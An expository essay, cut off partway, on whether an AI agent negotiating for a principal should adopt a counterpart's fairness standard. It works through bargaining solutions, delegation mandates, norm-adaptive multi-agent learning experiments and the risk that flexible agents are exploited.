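# Whether an AI Agent Representing a Principal Should Adopt a Counterpart's Fairness Standard

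## The parties, the fairness standards and the mandate

An AI agent that negotiates for a person or a firm will sometimes meet a counterpart whose idea of a fair deal differs from its principal's. The agent can adopt the counterpart's standard, keep the one its principal prefers, or look for terms between the two. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes AI negotiators at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone that already handle binding supplier deals in volumes no human team could manage.

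The principal is the person or organization the agent bargains for, and the agent's agreements bind the principal. The counterpart is the other party to the negotiation, or that party's agent.

### The running example

Take two delivery firms, A and B, that would both save money by sharing a warehouse. Each sends an AI agent to settle where the warehouse will stand, and there are two possible sites. Site X lies among A's customers. It is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, compared with carrying on separately. Site Y lies between the two firms' territories and is worth 2 to each. If the agents fail to agree (breakdown), the firms carry on as before and gain nothing. With A's payoff first:

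- deal X gives (4, 1)
- deal Y gives (2, 2)
- breakdown gives (0, 0)

Both firms prefer either site to no deal. A holds that the fair deal is the one with the greatest total gain, so it favors X, which produces 5 in total, over Y, which produces 4. B holds that the fair deal is the one that gives the most to whichever side gains less. That side gets 1 under X and 2 under Y, so B favors Y.

The numbers come from a small game in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021). Two players simultaneously pick one of two options. If they pick the same option, they get its payoffs. Otherwise, both get zero. So when each agent insists on its own side's standard, the firms get (0, 0), the worst outcome under both standards.

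Efficiency cannot settle the matter because X and Y are both Pareto-optimal. No available change to either would make one firm better off without making the other worse off.

The example assumes that each agent knows what every outcome is worth to both firms, which real bargainers seldom do. It also rules out cash payments between the firms, which real negotiations often include. If the payoffs were sums of money and A could pay B 1.5, site X plus the payment would leave each firm with 2.5. This outcome has the greatest total and is also better than Y for the worse-off side, so the two standards would agree. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) makes the general point that when money is a good enough measure of what each side wants, and the two can transfer it, Nash's solution gives both the same money profit. The dispute between A and B can arise only when terms come in packages or the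 agents have no permission to offer cash.

### Four fairness standards

A fairness standard is a rule that picks one outcome as fair from those that benefit both sides. Economists call it a bargaining solution when they state it as a function of the feasible payoffs and the payoffs if negotiations break down. In the formulas below, a and b are A's and B's payoffs from an outcome, and a₀ and b₀ are their payoffs from breakdown, which are both zero in the example.

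The feasible outcomes include lotteries. Suppose the agents agree to toss a coin, with site X on heads and site Y on tails. On average A gets 3 and B gets 1.5. Both agents must see the same coin, because two private coins would send them to different sites half the time. Nash allowed for such bargains, in which the two sides agree on "a probability method to decide who is to gain in the end". More generally, a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise is worth 2 + 2p to A and 2 − p to B, so applying each standard means choosing a value of p.

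The utilitarian standard, which is A's, maximizes a + b. In the example the total is 4 + p, which is highest when X is certain. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham. One argument for the standard is that it never gives up a large gain for one side to protect a small one for the other. Rachmilevitch later had a bargainer make this argument: "it will only cost you a little but will help me a lot".

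B uses the egalitarian standard, which selects the Pareto-optimal outcome that maximizes the smaller of the two gains, min(a − a₀, b − b₀). In the example, the smaller gain is always B's, 2 − p, and it is highest at p = 0, which is site Y. Under this standard, neither side has to accept a small gain so that the other can have a large one. The standard also has a property that Stastny and colleagues call resource monotonicity, which means that neither side ends up worse off when the available payoffs improve. The utilitarian standard lacks this property because a better option for A can shift the whole deal in A's favor.

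Nash's own solution maximizes the product of the gains, (a − a₀)(b − b₀). For the lottery that product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p), or 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at p = ½. The coin toss therefore scores 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, while X and Y score 4 each. Multiplying gains is not an obvious thing to do, and the case for it is indirect. Nash showed that only this rule meets a short list of conditions:

- it leaves no available gain unused
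- it gives equal payoffs when the two sides' positions are interchangeable
- it does not depend on the units in which either side's payoffs are written
- it keeps its answer when options that it did not pick drop out

The last condition is the least intuitive. The reason given in the lecture notes *Bargaining* is that removing other outcomes can only make the chosen one easier to justify.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of conditions leads to a different unique answer. Write a₁ and b₁ for the best payoff each side could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than breakdown. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which

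(a − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀) = (b − b₀) / (b₁ − b₀).

The appeal of this standard is that each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. A's best is 4 and B's best is 2, and the coin toss gives A 3 and B 1.5, which is 75% for each.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions agree on the coin toss only because of the particular numbers. If site X were worth 5 to A instead of 4, Nash's rule would give X a probability of 2/3 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give it 6/11. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives another case, in which a risk-averse agent and a risk-neutral agent divide a pie. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule leaves both with a utility of 0.618 and gives the risk-neutral agent a smaller share than Nash's rule would. The paper calls the choice between the two rules "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser". A more capable agent will compute either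 answer faster and more accurately, but its extra capability will not settle which one is fair.

| Standard | Rule | Outcome in the example | Payoffs (A, B) | Must payoffs be comparable between the sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | greatest total | X | (4, 1) | yes |
| Egalitarian | greatest smaller gain | Y | (2, 2) | yes |
| Nash | greatest product of gains | coin toss | (3, 1.5) on average | no |
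| Kalai-Smorodinsky | equal fractions of each side's best | coin toss | (3, 1.5) on average | no |

The last column matters because adding A's 4 to B's 1, or comparing them to find the smaller, makes sense only if a unit of payoff means the same thing on both sides. Suppose B switches to smaller units, so that all its payoffs triple. Nothing about the sites has changed, but X is now (4, 3) and Y is (2, 6). Y now has the greater total, 8 against 7, and X has the higher minimum, 3 against 2, so each firm's principle now selects the other firm's site. (With lotteries allowed, the egalitarian answer becomes X with probability 0.8, which gives each side 3.6.) The coin toss is unaffected, because it still gives the highest product of gains when every product triples, and it still gives B 75% of its best payoff.

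Rachmilevitch considers comparing parties' payoffs most natural when the payoffs represent willingness to pay, measured on a single money scale. Two firms with audited profits come close to meeting this condition. But the same sum can be negligible to one firm and enough to keep another in business for a year, so a counterpart may reasonably ask whether the numbers are meant to measure money or its importance to each firm.

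### Why some bargains cause no such dispute

If one site gave payoffs of (3, 2) and the other gave (2, 3), the firms would still have opposed interests, since each would prefer its own site, but they would no longer disagree about fairness. A coin toss would give each firm 2.5 on average. This would maximize both the total and the product of their gains, and give the firms equal gains and the same fraction of their best payoffs.

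Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b), the reversed pair (b, a) is attainable too. A standard is impartial if its recommendation stays the same when the two players swap names. In symmetric games, they point out, every impartial standard recommends the fair coin, provided the players can use one. In an asymmetric game the reversed pair may not exist; for example, no site gives B 4 and A 1. Without that pair, impartial standards can recommend different outcomes, and impartial people can disagree about which standard to follow.

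Not every demand counts as a fairness standard. Stastny and colleagues compare two deals, worth (15, 10) and (1, 11) to the two players. The second deal is Pareto-optimal because it is the best available for the second player. But it has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less, so no impartial standard would prefer it, and a counterpart who held out for it would only be asking for a higher payoff.

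The warehouse case is harder because both principles are respectable and each favors the firm that invokes it. Rachmilevitch notes that self-interested bargainers can phrase what they want as egalitarian or utilitarian arguments. A's agent cannot tell from the messages whether B believes in helping the worse-off side or chose that principle to justify the site it already preferred.

### The mandate

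How A's agent may respond to this depends on its mandate, which is what the principal has authorized, including the goal, the limits, what the agent may accept alone and what it must ask about. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that a mandate has a duration and a tolerance for risk, that it begins when the principal authorizes it, and that the principal can revoke it. Commercial versions of such mandates already exist. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that companies buying software through Amazon's online marketplace can now give an agent a budget and set rules for which purchases go to a person for approval.

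*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents that bargain on someone's behalf, usefully divides the possible terms of a negotiation into three zones. The agent may accept terms at or above an upper threshold without asking. It must never accept terms below a lower threshold, the principal's reservation value, which is the worst deal the principal would accept rather than have no deal. Between the two thresholds, the agent has to ask first, which turns an otherwise unauthorized step into an authorized one. Asking takes one turn of the negotiation in the benchmark, but it may take longer when a principal is unavailable. The thresholds can also change during a negotiation, and in 30% of the benchmark's situations the principal raises the reservation value partway through.

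*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) gives an example of the middle band. An agent was dividing $100 with a counterpart and had its user's permission to give up as much as $42. The counterpart had already backed out of tentative agreements at $40 and $41, and now wanted $43. Because this was a dollar over its limit, the agent asked its user whether to hold at $42 or take the deal. The user told it to offer $42 once more as a firm closing offer, and to accept $43 if the counterpart would not move.

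Mandates in ordinary language are often imprecise. In one test case from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a person selling a used Honda asks $15,000 and gives $12,000 as the absolute minimum. The seller tells the agent that they would be very disappointed to go that low, and that it should do so only for a buyer who is clearly serious and has walked away from other options. The agent therefore has to judge whether the buyer meets these conditions before accepting $12,000.

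For the warehouse, suppose that A's mandate lets the agent accept alone any outcome worth at least 3 to A, and that A's reservation value, its payoff from breakdown, is 0. The agent may then agree to site X without asking. Site Y is worth 2, which falls between these two values, so the agent must ask A. The coin toss has an average value of exactly 3, but half the time it ends at Y. If the mandate does not mention lotteries, it is unclear whether the agent should judge the toss by its average. The agent would do well to ask A before the toss, because afterwards the outcome is settled.

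These thresholds rank outcomes by what they are worth to A and don't address fairness. The car seller's briefing likewise contains prices and conditions but no view of what would be fair to the buyer. An agent may instead acquire its principal's fairness standard through training. In the setting that Stastny and colleagues study, two companies separately train systems to negotiate for them, and each system learns to pursue a particular standard before it meets the other.

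### What adopting a standard can mean

Suppose A's agent gets permission and agrees to site Y. Whether it has adopted B's standard depends on what "adopt" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

Adopting a standard can mean coming to believe in it. For an AI agent, this means a lasting change in how it ranks outcomes, made through training or standing instructions. It will again favor the worse-off side when it bargains for A with a third firm next month, even if that firm never asked for that.

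Adopting can also mean applying the standard to this deal only, with no commitment beyond it. The agent lets B's principle decide the warehouse question, even if new information changes the result. If a late survey showed that site Y was worth only 0.8 to A, then A would be the worse-off side at Y, with less than the 1 that B gets at X. B's standard would no longer pick Y, and A's agent could say so and reopen the question.

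The agent may instead accept the outcome that the standard recommends without agreeing to the standard itself. It takes site Y because 2 is better than 0, and it would have taken Y even if the counterpart had offered no principle. Because it has conceded only a location, after the late survey it could still complain that 0.8 is a poor return, but it could not appeal to the standard.

If no such survey arrives, all three lead to the same signed contract, with payoffs (2, 2). They differ in what the agent will do next time, what B can expect of it, and what A would need to have authorized. A firm might accept losing one argument about a warehouse and still object strongly if its agent adopted a new standard of fairness.

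### The choice the agent faces

If A's agent adopts B's standard, in any of these senses, A gets 2. If it holds to A's standard and insists on X, A gets 4 if B gives way and 0 if B insists too. The coin toss is a compromise that gives A 3 on average, but B also has to accept it, and it gives B half a unit less on average than Y does.

The choice between these courses depends partly on whether yielding invites exploitation. A strategy is exploitable if a counterpart can gain by professing a more self-serving standard than it would otherwise have named. Stastny and colleagues call a strategy norm-adaptive if it can play by more than one fairness standard, depending on what the counterpart does. That flexibility prevents deadlocks, but it also gives B a reason to choose carefully which standard it announces. The choice also depends on how much the parties would lose if talks broke down. In the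 example, the two firms would lose a combined gain of at least 4, but the loss can be far larger or trivial in other cases. Finally, the agent may lack the authority to make the concession. A's mandate may cover the terms of site Y without settling whether the agent may give up A's view of fairness to get them, and agency law has its own rules on that question.

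## The case for adopting the counterpart's standard

If B's agent will not give up its standard, A's agent can accept site Y, worth 2, or get nothing. Accepting Y is better for both firms. By A's own standard of fairness, X is the best site, but Y is a close second and is better than no deal, since the total gain is 4 at Y and 0 without a deal.

An agent that sincerely holds A's standard, the greatest total gain, should yield to B more readily here than one that only wants the better site for A. Let q be the probability that B gives way if A's agent insists on X. Insisting is worth 4q to A and yielding is worth a sure 2, so insisting is better for A when q is above 50%. An agent that wanted the greatest total gain would compare 5q with a sure 4, and would insist only if q were above 80%.

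B's standard is also reasonable, so A's agent can't take B's refusal of site X as proof of bad faith or count on further argument to change B's mind. An agent that negotiates often will meet some counterparts that hold firmly to a standard other than A's. If it can negotiate only by A's standard, it will lose each of those deals.

### Arguing from a standard and yielding to it

Handbooks for human negotiators have long recommended learning the other side's standard, mostly as a way to win the argument. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, describes the method as appealing to principles instead of engaging in a contest of wills. For example, two people haggling over a used car can look up the model in a price guide instead of trading offers.

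The best-known version of this argument comes from *Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton. GCMC Weekly's *Getting To Yes* (2013), a blog summary of the relevant chapter, gives the tactical reason that any standard the other side proposes can help persuade them, and that a case has more effect when made in their terms. G. Richard Shell, who teaches negotiation at the Wharton School, adds a psychological reason in his book *Bargaining for Advantage* (1999). According to Guthrie, in *Using Bargaining for Advantage in Law School Negotiation Courses*, Shell holds that negotiators feel a need to stay consistent with authoritative standards. Appealing to such a standard gives a negotiator what Shell calls "normative leverage", especially if the other party already considers the standard legitimate and relevant.

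For example, if the late survey cut site Y's worth to A to 0.8, an agent that understands B's standard could point out that B's own principle now selects X, and so win its preferred site, worth 4. An argument from totals alone would be unlikely to persuade B, which has already rejected totals as the measure.

The agent can also test whether B really holds the standard. GCMC Weekly describes checking for reciprocity: a person buying a house from an estate agency asks whether the agency uses the same standard contract when it buys. A's agent could ask whether B also favored the worse-off side in deals where B stood to gain more.

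A's agent can argue from B's standard without committing to accept whatever that standard selects, because A need not share B's premise. An agent that has just relied on the standard will, however, find it awkward to dismiss it a week later. The question of yielding arises only when the agent has no arguments left under B's standard. With the original payoffs and no cash, that standard selects Y however well the agent understands it, and the agent must decide whether to accept Y.

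The handbooks help less with that decision. In *Using Principled Negotiation to Resolve Disagreements*, Harvard's Program on Negotiation repeats the book's rule that one should yield to principle and never to pressure, and the book counts a mere refusal to budge as pressure. If each side advocates a different standard, the Program suggests looking for an objective reason to prefer one (such as wider use), compromising, or letting a neutral third party choose. It recommends walking away from a party that presses an illegitimate standard and won't listen to reason. But B's standard is legitimate, and B may have listened carefully and still not moved. Accepting Y would then mean yielding to both a principle and a refusal to budge, so the rule doesn't settle whether to accept it.

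The advice also assumes that a negotiator uses what it knows about the other side, which not every AI agent does. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language-model negotiators often worked out early and correctly what their partner valued, but this only weakly affected how they bargained.

### How an agent can hold several standards

Stastny and colleagues turned the idea of yielding to another standard into an algorithm. Their starting point is a definition of a norm, which is broader than a fairness standard because it includes what happens when someone breaks it. For two players, a norm consists of:

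- the policies that comply with it, for each player
- a rule for each player that reads the history of play and returns true or false, according to whether the other has deviated
- the punishment policies that each player switches to when its rule returns true

Suppose the two firms had to choose a site again every month, so that the warehouse example fits this definition. Under one possible norm, both agents always choose X, and each keeps choosing X even if the other chooses Y. Another norm is the same with X and Y swapped. Neither norm needs any further punishment for deviating, because both firms earn nothing in a month when their agents choose differently.

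A norm-adaptive policy has a set of at least two norms and a function that assigns one of them to every possible history. The agent then acts as some policy compatible with the assigned norm would. Each norm in the set must be assigned to some history, so an agent that lists the egalitarian standard but would never act on it does not qualify. Stastny and colleagues note that a procedure for choosing between norms can itself be a higher-order norm. The two sides can disagree about that norm too. A might propose a coin toss to decide whose standard applies, while B might think that the side with less to gain should decide.

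Stastny and colleagues' algorithm builds on approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich published in 2017. The original trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximize total payoff, and a separate, selfish policy for punishment. During play, the agent compares the reward from the counterpart's actual move with the reward from the move the cooperative policy would have made. If the difference indicates defection, the agent punishes the counterpart for a while and then returns to cooperation. Stastny and colleagues let the cooperative policies maximize any welfare function (their term for a fairness standard written as a formula), and they replaced the selfish policy with one that minimizes the counterpart's reward.

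An agent of this kind still has only one standard, and it can fail in two ways. In the monthly warehouse game, it does not register a clash as defection, because B gains nothing by choosing Y while A chooses X, so the agent keeps choosing X. In more complex games, it makes the opposite error and punishes a counterpart that is acting on an impartial standard.

The norm-adaptive version replaces the single welfare function with a set of them, and works as follows.

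1. The agent picks a welfare function from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and plays the cooperative policy for it.
2. If it detects that the counterpart is merely following a different welfare function, it draws again from the set.
3. If it detects defection, it punishes as before.

In its last two steps, the agent checks whether B holds a different standard before it considers punishment, so it does not retaliate against B for being egalitarian.

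In the monthly game, suppose B's agent always chooses Y, while A's agent holds both standards, starts with its own and notices the clash after one month. A's agent then picks between the standards at random with equal odds each month until the two agents match. On average they lose the first month and one more, so over 20 months A gets about 36 (18 months at 2 each). A would have received 40 if its agent had chosen Y from the start and 0 if it had never switched. If both agents hold both standards and pick at random with equal odds, they lose one month on average and then settle on X or Y with equal probability. Their average payoff from then on is (3, 1.5), the same as from the coin toss, though neither agent proposed one.

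### What the experiments found

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four games, two of which have a single outcome that everyone would recognize as cooperation. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting colored coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's color, so they cooperate by each collecting only coins of their own color.

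The other two games allow a dispute about fairness. One is the repeated game with the warehouse payoffs. The other is an asymmetric version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at a time. Both players must step onto the Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching color can collect the Disagreement coin. Always going for the Cooperation coin maximizes the total payoff but benefits one player more than the other. A standard that takes inequality into account will therefore let the disadvantaged player take a Disagreement coin now and then without retaliation.

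Some agents used the tit-for-tat algorithm with a single welfare function, either utilitarian or inequity-averse. The inequity-averse function is the total payoff minus β times the gap between the two players' recent rewards, where β sets how much inequality counts. In a single month of the warehouse game, X scores 5 − 3β and Y scores 4, so Y scores higher when β exceeds one third. Other agents learned by LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which has no explicit fairness standard. According to *Best Response Shaping* (2024), a LOLA agent with parameters θ₁ maximizes V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after an opponent with parameters θ₂ takes one more learning step, while an ordinary learner maximizes V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

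After training, the agents played both with the partners they had trained with (self-play) and with agents from separate training runs (cross-play). For each welfare function, Stastny and colleagues calculated a pair's improvement over breakdown as a share of the greatest possible improvement, then used the higher share as the pair's score. With the warehouse's two standards, X and Y would both score 1, the coin toss 0.9 and breakdown 0. The score therefore measures whether the players found a good deal, but a deal in which one side always gives way can still score 1.

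In the games with one cooperative outcome, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, their scores fell slightly if they had the same welfare function and sharply if they had different ones. Nobody gave the LOLA agents a standard, but in the repeated warehouse game some training runs settled on X and others on Y, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate.

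The norm-adaptive agents did much better. In the repeated warehouse game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. The scores for the asymmetric Coin Game were:

| First player's standards | Second player: utilitarian | Second player: inequity-averse | Second player: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
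| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian first player paired with an inequity-averse second player scored 0.12. Letting the second player hold both standards raised the score to 0.69, and letting the first player hold both raised it to 0.91. Two plain utilitarians scored only 0.82, so 0.69 is closer to the practical maximum for that pairing than it appears.

The 0.92 is odd because the standards differ there too. In that pairing the first player is inequity-averse and the second is utilitarian, yet they do almost as well as two agents with the same standard. Stastny and colleagues don't explain the gap between 0.12 and 0.92. The likely reason is that the Cooperation coin favors one of the players, apparently the first. If the favored player is utilitarian and the other is inequity-averse, the disadvantaged player takes Disagreement coins, and the favored player treats this as defection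 and punishes it. With the standards reversed, the favored player is willing to let the other have some Disagreement coins, and the other, being utilitarian, doesn't try to take them, so neither does anything that the other would punish.

If that explanation is right, the damage comes mainly from clashes in which each side's standard favors that side, as in the warehouse case. The more recent *Sharing the Road* (2026) reports a similar lopsidedness, although it compared having a fairness objective with not having one. Language-model agents bargained over road space for autonomous and human-driven vehicles. They agreed in 99% of trials when both sides had a fairness objective, and in 84% or 55% when only one did, depending on which side had it.

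One result in the Coin Game table counts slightly against flexibility. When the second player is utilitarian, the score falls from 0.92 to 0.85 if the first player holds both standards instead of only the inequity-averse one. Stastny and colleagues argue that adding standards to an agent's set leaves both players at least as well off. The drop doesn't refute this, since the score is not a payoff and the table gives no margins of error. The score may have dropped only because the first player tried out a standard it didn't need.

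Other details also limit the conclusions. In the repeated warehouse game, the researchers discarded some utilitarian training runs that had learned the egalitarian outcome. In the asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents, so the researchers labeled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". Pairing agents from the two groups produced little extra failure, so the clear evidence of a clash in that game comes from the tit-for-tat agents. Those agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, chose from standards the researchers had written down, and switched standards by a fixed procedure.

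### What researchers have built since

These were small reinforcement-learning agents from 2021, some using lookup tables and others modest neural networks. They had no language, so an agent could learn its counterpart's standard only by watching its behavior. A present-day agent can ask B what it considers fair and avoid losing those months, although B may not answer truthfully.

Much of the later work in this line has tried to make agents cooperate without being exploited. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's main weaknesses: it assumes that the agent knows how its opponent learns, relies on noisy calculations, and considers only immediate effects on the opponent's learning. *Best Response Shaping* reports that one successor, POLA, reached cooperation that opponents could not exploit in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. Everyone agrees what cooperation is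 in those games, so the result does not show what POLA would do in the warehouse.

These successors have a mixed record. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reran many of the methods and closely reproduced LOLA's published result (−1.04 against −1.06). It excluded two newer methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, from its tournament because they failed its checks. M-FOS, which treats opponent shaping as a learning problem in itself, reached the target in only one of three self-play runs in the Coin Game.

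Researchers have since studied the same concerns in language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains them to cooperate and resist exploitation in games of mixed interests. It also describes ShapeLLM, a method that lets language-model agents steer opponents into outcomes that the agents then exploit. An agent that adapts readily is more vulnerable to such an opponent.

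Research on fairness among learning agents has tended to build in a single measure of fairness. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes, among other methods, one that subtracts one penalty from an agent's reward when others get more than it does and another when they get less. Two firms that chose different measures, or weighted the penalties differently, could still find their agents in conflict.

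The negotiating agent in *ASTRA* (2025) comes closer to the 2021 idea. It separately tracks how fair its partner's offers are and how hard the partner is bargaining. It mostly answers greed with competitive tactics and generosity with collaboration. But when a partner made a fair offer and would not go further, the agent sometimes conceded to try to get a concession in return. Like the 2021 algorithm, it distinguishes a firm partner from an unfair one and doesn't always punish firmness.

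### How a counterpart can exploit flexibility

Stastny and colleagues raise the main objection to their own proposal. If an agent willing to play by either of two standards meets one that will play only by the inequity-averse standard, the two will avoid breakdown but end up on that standard, so the inflexible agent will have chosen the terms.

They also show that the problem does not come from a flaw in their algorithm. The argument uses equilibria, which are pairs of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. In the monthly warehouse game, both agents always choosing X is an equilibrium worth (4, 1) a month, and both always choosing Y is another, worth (2, 2). Now suppose the agents follow different equilibria, so A's agent always chooses X and B's always chooses Y.

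Take A's payoff first. B's agent is doing what it would do in the Y equilibrium, and the best that A can get against that is 2; otherwise A would have had a reason to leave the Y equilibrium. The policy A's agent has brought is one of the possible replies, so it can't earn more than 2. B is in the same position with respect to the X equilibrium. Its best reply to A's policy earns 1, so the policy it has brought earns at most 1. If U marks the policies of the utilitarian equilibrium and E those of the egalitarian one,

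V_A(A plays U, B plays E) ≤ V_A(both play E) = 2

V_B(A plays U, B plays E) ≤ V_B(both play U) = 1.

The firms can get at most (2, 1). Stastny and colleagues state the bound as the smaller of each side's two equilibrium payoffs. Strictly, the reasoning limits each side to its payoff under the other's standard, which is the smaller one only when each side's own standard gives it a higher payoff. If A were the egalitarian and B the utilitarian, the limits would be 4 for A and 2 for B, which would not really restrict either firm. That fits the 0.92 in the Coin Game, where the standards differed but apparently did not favor the players who held them.

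The bound is an upper limit, and agents that simply insist will do far worse, getting (0, 0) every month. Even reaching the limit is wasteful, because the only mixture of outcomes that gives exactly (2, 1) has the firms using X a third of the time, using Y a third of the time and failing to agree the rest of the time.

An agent can beat the bound only by using a policy that is not part of an equilibrium. Suppose A's agent plays X with any counterpart that accepts X, but switches to Y if the counterpart insists on Y. It reaches a Pareto-optimal deal with both kinds of counterpart. But a counterpart that would have accepted X and received 1 can get 2 by insisting on Y, which lowers A's payoff from 4 to 2. Switching makes the policy both robust and exploitable. This problem remains even when the agents can coordinate through messages.

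How much this matters depends on who the counterparts are. Suppose a fraction s of them will never accept X, and the others would accept it from an agent that insisted. A rigid agent earns nothing from the holdouts and 4 from each of the others, for an average of 4(1 − s). A flexible agent earns 2 from each holdout. It earns 4 from each of the others, except for a fraction m of them who notice its flexibility and insist on Y, which leaves it with 2. Its average is 2s + (1 − s)(4 − 2m), which exceeds the rigid agent's when s is greater than m(1 − s). If a fifth of counterparts are holdouts, the flexible agent does better as long as fewer than a quarter of the others take advantage of it. If all the others take advantage of it, it does better only when holdouts are the majority.

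The second fraction is unlikely to stay fixed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) points out that people may rationally bargain harder when they realize they are dealing with a language model that concedes easily. The claim that adding a standard to an agent's set harms nobody is based on comparing outcomes against a given counterpart, and largely leaves out how counterparts will behave once they know about the addition.

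### Limiting and weighting the standards

Defenders of flexibility can reply that an agent need not be open to every standard. Suppose B proposes a third site, Z, worth 0.5 to A and 2.2 to B, and calls it fair. An impartial standard must rate Z as highly as the swapped deal, in which A gets 2.2 and B gets 0.5. But site X, at (4, 1), gives both firms more than the swapped deal, so any impartial standard that counts a gain to both sides as an improvement must rank X above Z. A's agent can therefore reject Z without knowing which such standard B claims to hold. This test rules out neither X nor Y.

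With its set limited in this way, A's agent will accept nothing worse than Y in the warehouse case. B can still exploit A by picking whichever impartial standard suits B best, but it can't push A below 2.

The test works only if the firms measure payoffs on a common scale. If B again triples its numbers by using smaller units, X becomes (4, 3), Y becomes (2, 6) and Z becomes (0.5, 6.6). Swapping Z's payoffs now gives (6.6, 0.5). X no longer gives A more than that, and Y doesn't either, so Z would pass the test. A's agent should settle how to measure the payoffs before it agrees to consider any impartial standard that B proposes.

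Stastny and colleagues also suggest that the agent favor its principal's standard when it draws from the set, and that it give more weight to standards the counterpart is likely to hold, which makes agreement quicker. These two adjustments conflict when A and B disagree. The table below shows the effect of the first adjustment over 20 months of the monthly game, assuming that each agent draws a standard every month until their choices match and that both then keep to the matching site.

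| Chance that A's agent draws A's standard | A's average monthly payoff once settled, if B draws evenly | Months lost if B always chooses Y | Months lost if B favors its own standard equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 7.9 | 4.5 |

A strong preference works well against an evenly balanced counterpart and badly against a stubborn one. If B weights its own standard just as heavily, the firms still settle on X half the time and Y half the time, but only after a longer deadlock. A mild preference does little harm in any of these cases, but it also gains little, and a counterpart that always chooses Y will still get Y.

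## The case for holding to the principal's standard

The first argument for holding to A's standard is that if agents yield to whatever standard the other side professes, counterparts benefit from professing self-serving ones. A counterpart could get Y from a flexible agent by insisting that bargains should favor the worse-off side, even if it doesn't believe this.

### The incentive to misstate a standard

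Suppose B has no view about fairness and only wants the best terms it can get. If A's agent will settle by any impartial standard that B names, B can work out in advance what it would get under each one. B loses nothing by professing a standard it doesn't hold, so it will profess the one that gives it the most. Of the four standards described earlier, that is the egalitarian one. If B were in A's position, it would profess to be a utilitarian instead.

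If A's agent insists on X, B gains nothing from the claim, because it can have only X or nothing and so takes X. B has an incentive to misstate its standard only if it thinks A's agent might yield, so A can remove that incentive by sending an agent that B knows won't.

### How parties choose their standards

In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, the Yale economist Barry Nalebuff describes a negotiation of this kind that he took part in. He says the other company was 2,000 times the size of his and could buy ingredients so much more cheaply that a deal would save $5 million. The larger company wanted $4 million of this. It argued that the money would change the lives of people at the small company but hardly matter at the larger one, so an 80–20 split would give both sides about the same benefit. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company,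 it could easily give up 80%. Each side would then be making a comparable sacrifice relative to getting the whole $5 million.

Both arguments appeal to equality and rely on the same fact about how much the money mattered to each side. Nalebuff finds no theoretical reason to prefer equal gains to equal sacrifices, or the reverse, and expects that "each side will pick the perspective that favors them".

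B's standard has the same ambiguity. B measures gains over breakdown, and by that measure the worse-off side does best at Y. A could propose measuring what each firm gives up compared with its best outcome, where A's best payoff is 4 and B's is 2. At site Y, A would give up 2 and B nothing. At X, B would give up 1 and A nothing. To keep the larger sacrifice as small as possible, the firms would use a lottery that gives X with probability 2/3. Each would give up 2/3 on average, and the average payoffs would be 3.33 for A and 1.33 for B. So B would do worse under this version of its own principle than under the coin toss.

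Experiments have given mixed results on which version people find fairer. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study in which people who divided tokens of unequal value came closer to equal sacrifices, but also a 1979 game in which eight of nine settlements were at or near equal gains.

A single negotiation, described by one of the parties, is thin evidence for a general habit. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, looked for the habit on a larger scale. In 2004 they emailed about 1,500 people involved in international climate policy, of whom 230 took part in a survey. It asked how strongly the European Union, the United States, Russia, and the developing countries of the G77 together with China would support each of four rules for sharing the burden of cutting emissions:

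- egalitarian: each country gets emission rights in proportion to its population
- sovereignty: every country cuts its current emissions by the same percentage
- polluter-pays: each country bears costs in proportion to its emissions
- ability-to-pay: each country bears costs in proportion to its GDP

The researchers separately projected what each rule would cost each party in 2020. For the EU, the polluter-pays rule was the cheapest, followed by ability-to-pay, sovereignty and the egalitarian rule. Expectations of EU support followed the same order, with 78%, 56%, 51% and 40% of respondents expecting the EU to support these rules strongly. In statistical tests that controlled for respondents' own characteristics, the EU, Russia and the United States all appeared to give less support to rules that would cost them more.

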